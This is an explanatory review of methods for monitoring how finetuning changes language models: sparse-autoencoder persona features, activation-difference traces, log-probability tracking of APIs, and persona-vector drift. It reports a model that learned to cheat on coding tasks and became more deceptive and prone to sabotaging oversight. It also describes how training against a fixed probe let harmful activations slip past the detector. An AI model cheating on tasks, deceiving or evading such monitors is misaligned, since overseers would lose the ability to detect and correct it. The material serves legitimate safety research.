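A developer has to name a trait before extracting a persona vector for it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI instead searched for whatever finetuning had changed inside the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder to represent GPT-4o's activations with 2.1 million features. They then finetuned GPT-4o on bad advice and used 44 prompts that can bring out misaligned answers to compare how active each feature was before and after.

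They took 1,000 features whose activity had risen and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activations made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in finetuned models.

The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. But the researchers had used many of the same misaligned models to find the feature, so it may work less well on new ones.

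#### When 5% of the data are incorrect

The OpenAI group also varied the share of incorrect replies in datasets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice (1,500 examples) was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code (4,500 examples) was insecure. The toxic-persona feature was already much more active when 5% of replies (300 examples) were incorrect and the misalignment score was still 0%.

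Each result comes from a separate finished model, so these results do not establish that the feature changes before behaviour within a training run. Testing that would require measuring both at the same checkpoints. The feature may just be more sensitive than the behavioural test, as log-probabilities are.

The signal at 5% correctly points a developer checking the data to 300 bad examples, but it could be a false alarm for a developer deciding whether to release the model, who might reject it even though it hardly ever misbehaves.

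The feature may also detect problems that the main test misses. It was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% for misalignment on the main test, but it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight in other tests.

The group then repeated the first step of the search using only the finetuning data, without the misalignment prompts. The toxic-persona feature was still among the 100 that rose most. A developer who did not suspect misalignment might therefore find it by reading examples of what activates each feature, but would still need to work out which of the 100 features matter.

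### Traces in unrelated text

Another method does not require a list of features. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run ordinary web text through a model before and after finetuning. They compute the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens and average it over 10,000 texts, which gives one vector per position.

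To interpret a vector, they insert it into a short prompt and see which words the model is likely to produce next. They also add it to the finetuned model's activations and read the resulting replies. For a model finetuned on risky financial advice, the likely words included "stocks" and "investments". For a Qwen model finetuned on number lists from a cat-loving teacher model, they included "cat" and "kitty".

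The researchers tested 33 finetuned models. They gave GPT-5 the words and steered replies obtained from each model's activations, let it ask the model five questions, and asked it what the finetuning had been about. GPT-5 identified the general subject for 91% of the models. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The method therefore works well when a developer isn't looking for a particular trait, at least for very narrowly finetuned models.

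Minder and colleagues warn that such models may be poor stand-ins for ordinary finetuning. They found little or no trace of this kind after general chat training. They suspect overfitting. If every example concerns the same subject, the model can reduce its loss by keeping that subject active even on unrelated text. When they replaced this component with the original model's activations, performance worsened on the finetuning data in all three models they checked and improved on ordinary text in two of them.

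Mixing in other data weakened the traces. In models trained on 40,000 documents containing false facts, adding only 4,000 pieces of web text greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably describe the finetuning. One Llama model also learned the false facts less well, so weaker learning may explain part of the reduction.

This caution also applies to tests of persona vectors on datasets where nearly every reply is harmful. A shift that is easy to detect there might be much smaller when harmful replies make up only a few per cent of a varied dataset. The OpenAI result at 5% is more encouraging, but the other 95% of that data came from the same narrow field, and the researchers already knew which feature to measure.

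### Detecting changes from outside

Users of a commercial model usually can't see its activations, but some APIs return log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these to detect when a provider has changed a model. They send only the letter "x" and request one token and the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

The values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because the provider processes other users' requests at the same time. The researchers therefore repeat the request and average each token's log-probability over two periods. If these averages are ā₁ and ā₂, the difference over n tokens is

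$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert \bar{a}_{1,i} - \bar{a}_{2,i} \rvert$$

To judge whether S is larger than expected by chance, they repeatedly shuffle the requests between the two periods and recalculate S. If few shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

In tests on five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the method could detect a single step of full finetuning. LoRA was harder to detect, because one LoRA step changed the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of full finetuning did. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods.

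The group also monitored 189 model endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so these checks could have missed many small updates. The rate of false alarms is unknown because no provider confirmed a specific change. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

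The method cannot show which trait changed, or even whether the weights changed. New hardware, a different system prompt, compressed weights and further finetuning can all alter the probabilities after "x". An update that makes a model flatter its users might change these probabilities in much the same way as one that makes it faster.

With a more specific prompt, such as a question about H2O that calls for a one-word answer, a rise in the probability of "Agua" would suggest a change in language. But the API returns only the most likely tokens, so a user could measure this only once "Agua" was among them. To detect flattery or malice, the user would still need to sample replies and judge them.

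### What each method needs, and what can drift

| Method | Needed in advance | Cost | Errors in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vector | Weights, a named trait and prompts that bring it out | One pass through a set of prompts per checkpoint | False alarms on 25.5% of safe checkpoints |
| Seven-trait monitor | The same for seven traits, plus earlier runs with measured misalignment | Similar per checkpoint, after costly fitting | False alarms on 2.0% of safe checkpoints, more misses in new settings |
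| Toxic-persona feature | Weights, a sparse autoencoder and a way to choose the feature | Low per checkpoint, after training the autoencoder | None among the models compared, many of which helped to select it |
| Activation differences | Weights before and after finetuning, but no named trait | 10,000 short texts through both models, then interpretation | Subject not identified for 9% of narrowly trained models |
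| Log-probability tracking | An API that returns log-probabilities | About $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Unknown for commercial models |

The first three methods also assume that a direction found before finetuning keeps its meaning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested the stability of persona vectors over the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, a much longer period than finetuning. Vectors extracted after just 0.22% of pretraining still steered the fully trained chat model, but the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones.

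A direction can therefore still work for steering after it has become a poor measure of the trait. If the old and new directions have a cosine of 0.3, a shift of 1 along the new one would register as 0.3 along the old one, and unrelated changes could hide it. Finetuning is far shorter than pretraining, so the directions probably move less, and the fixed directions in Nghiem's test worked well in most LoRA runs. Still, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, leaves open whether its map of trait directions still holds after finetuning. For some traits, the standard procedure could not extract a direction from the original model.

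The risk is greater if training targets the measured direction. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against a fixed detector moved the activations of harmful replies across the detector's boundary, so it stopped flagging them. Harmful and harmless replies remained distinguishable, so a newly fitted detector could have separated them. Preventative steering may create a similar problem, because it changes how training moves the model along the persona vector. A developer who steers with a vector should therefore not rely on the same vector to check the result. Extracting the vector again at a few checkpoints would show how far the direction has moved, and sampling replies would test whether the trait is absent.
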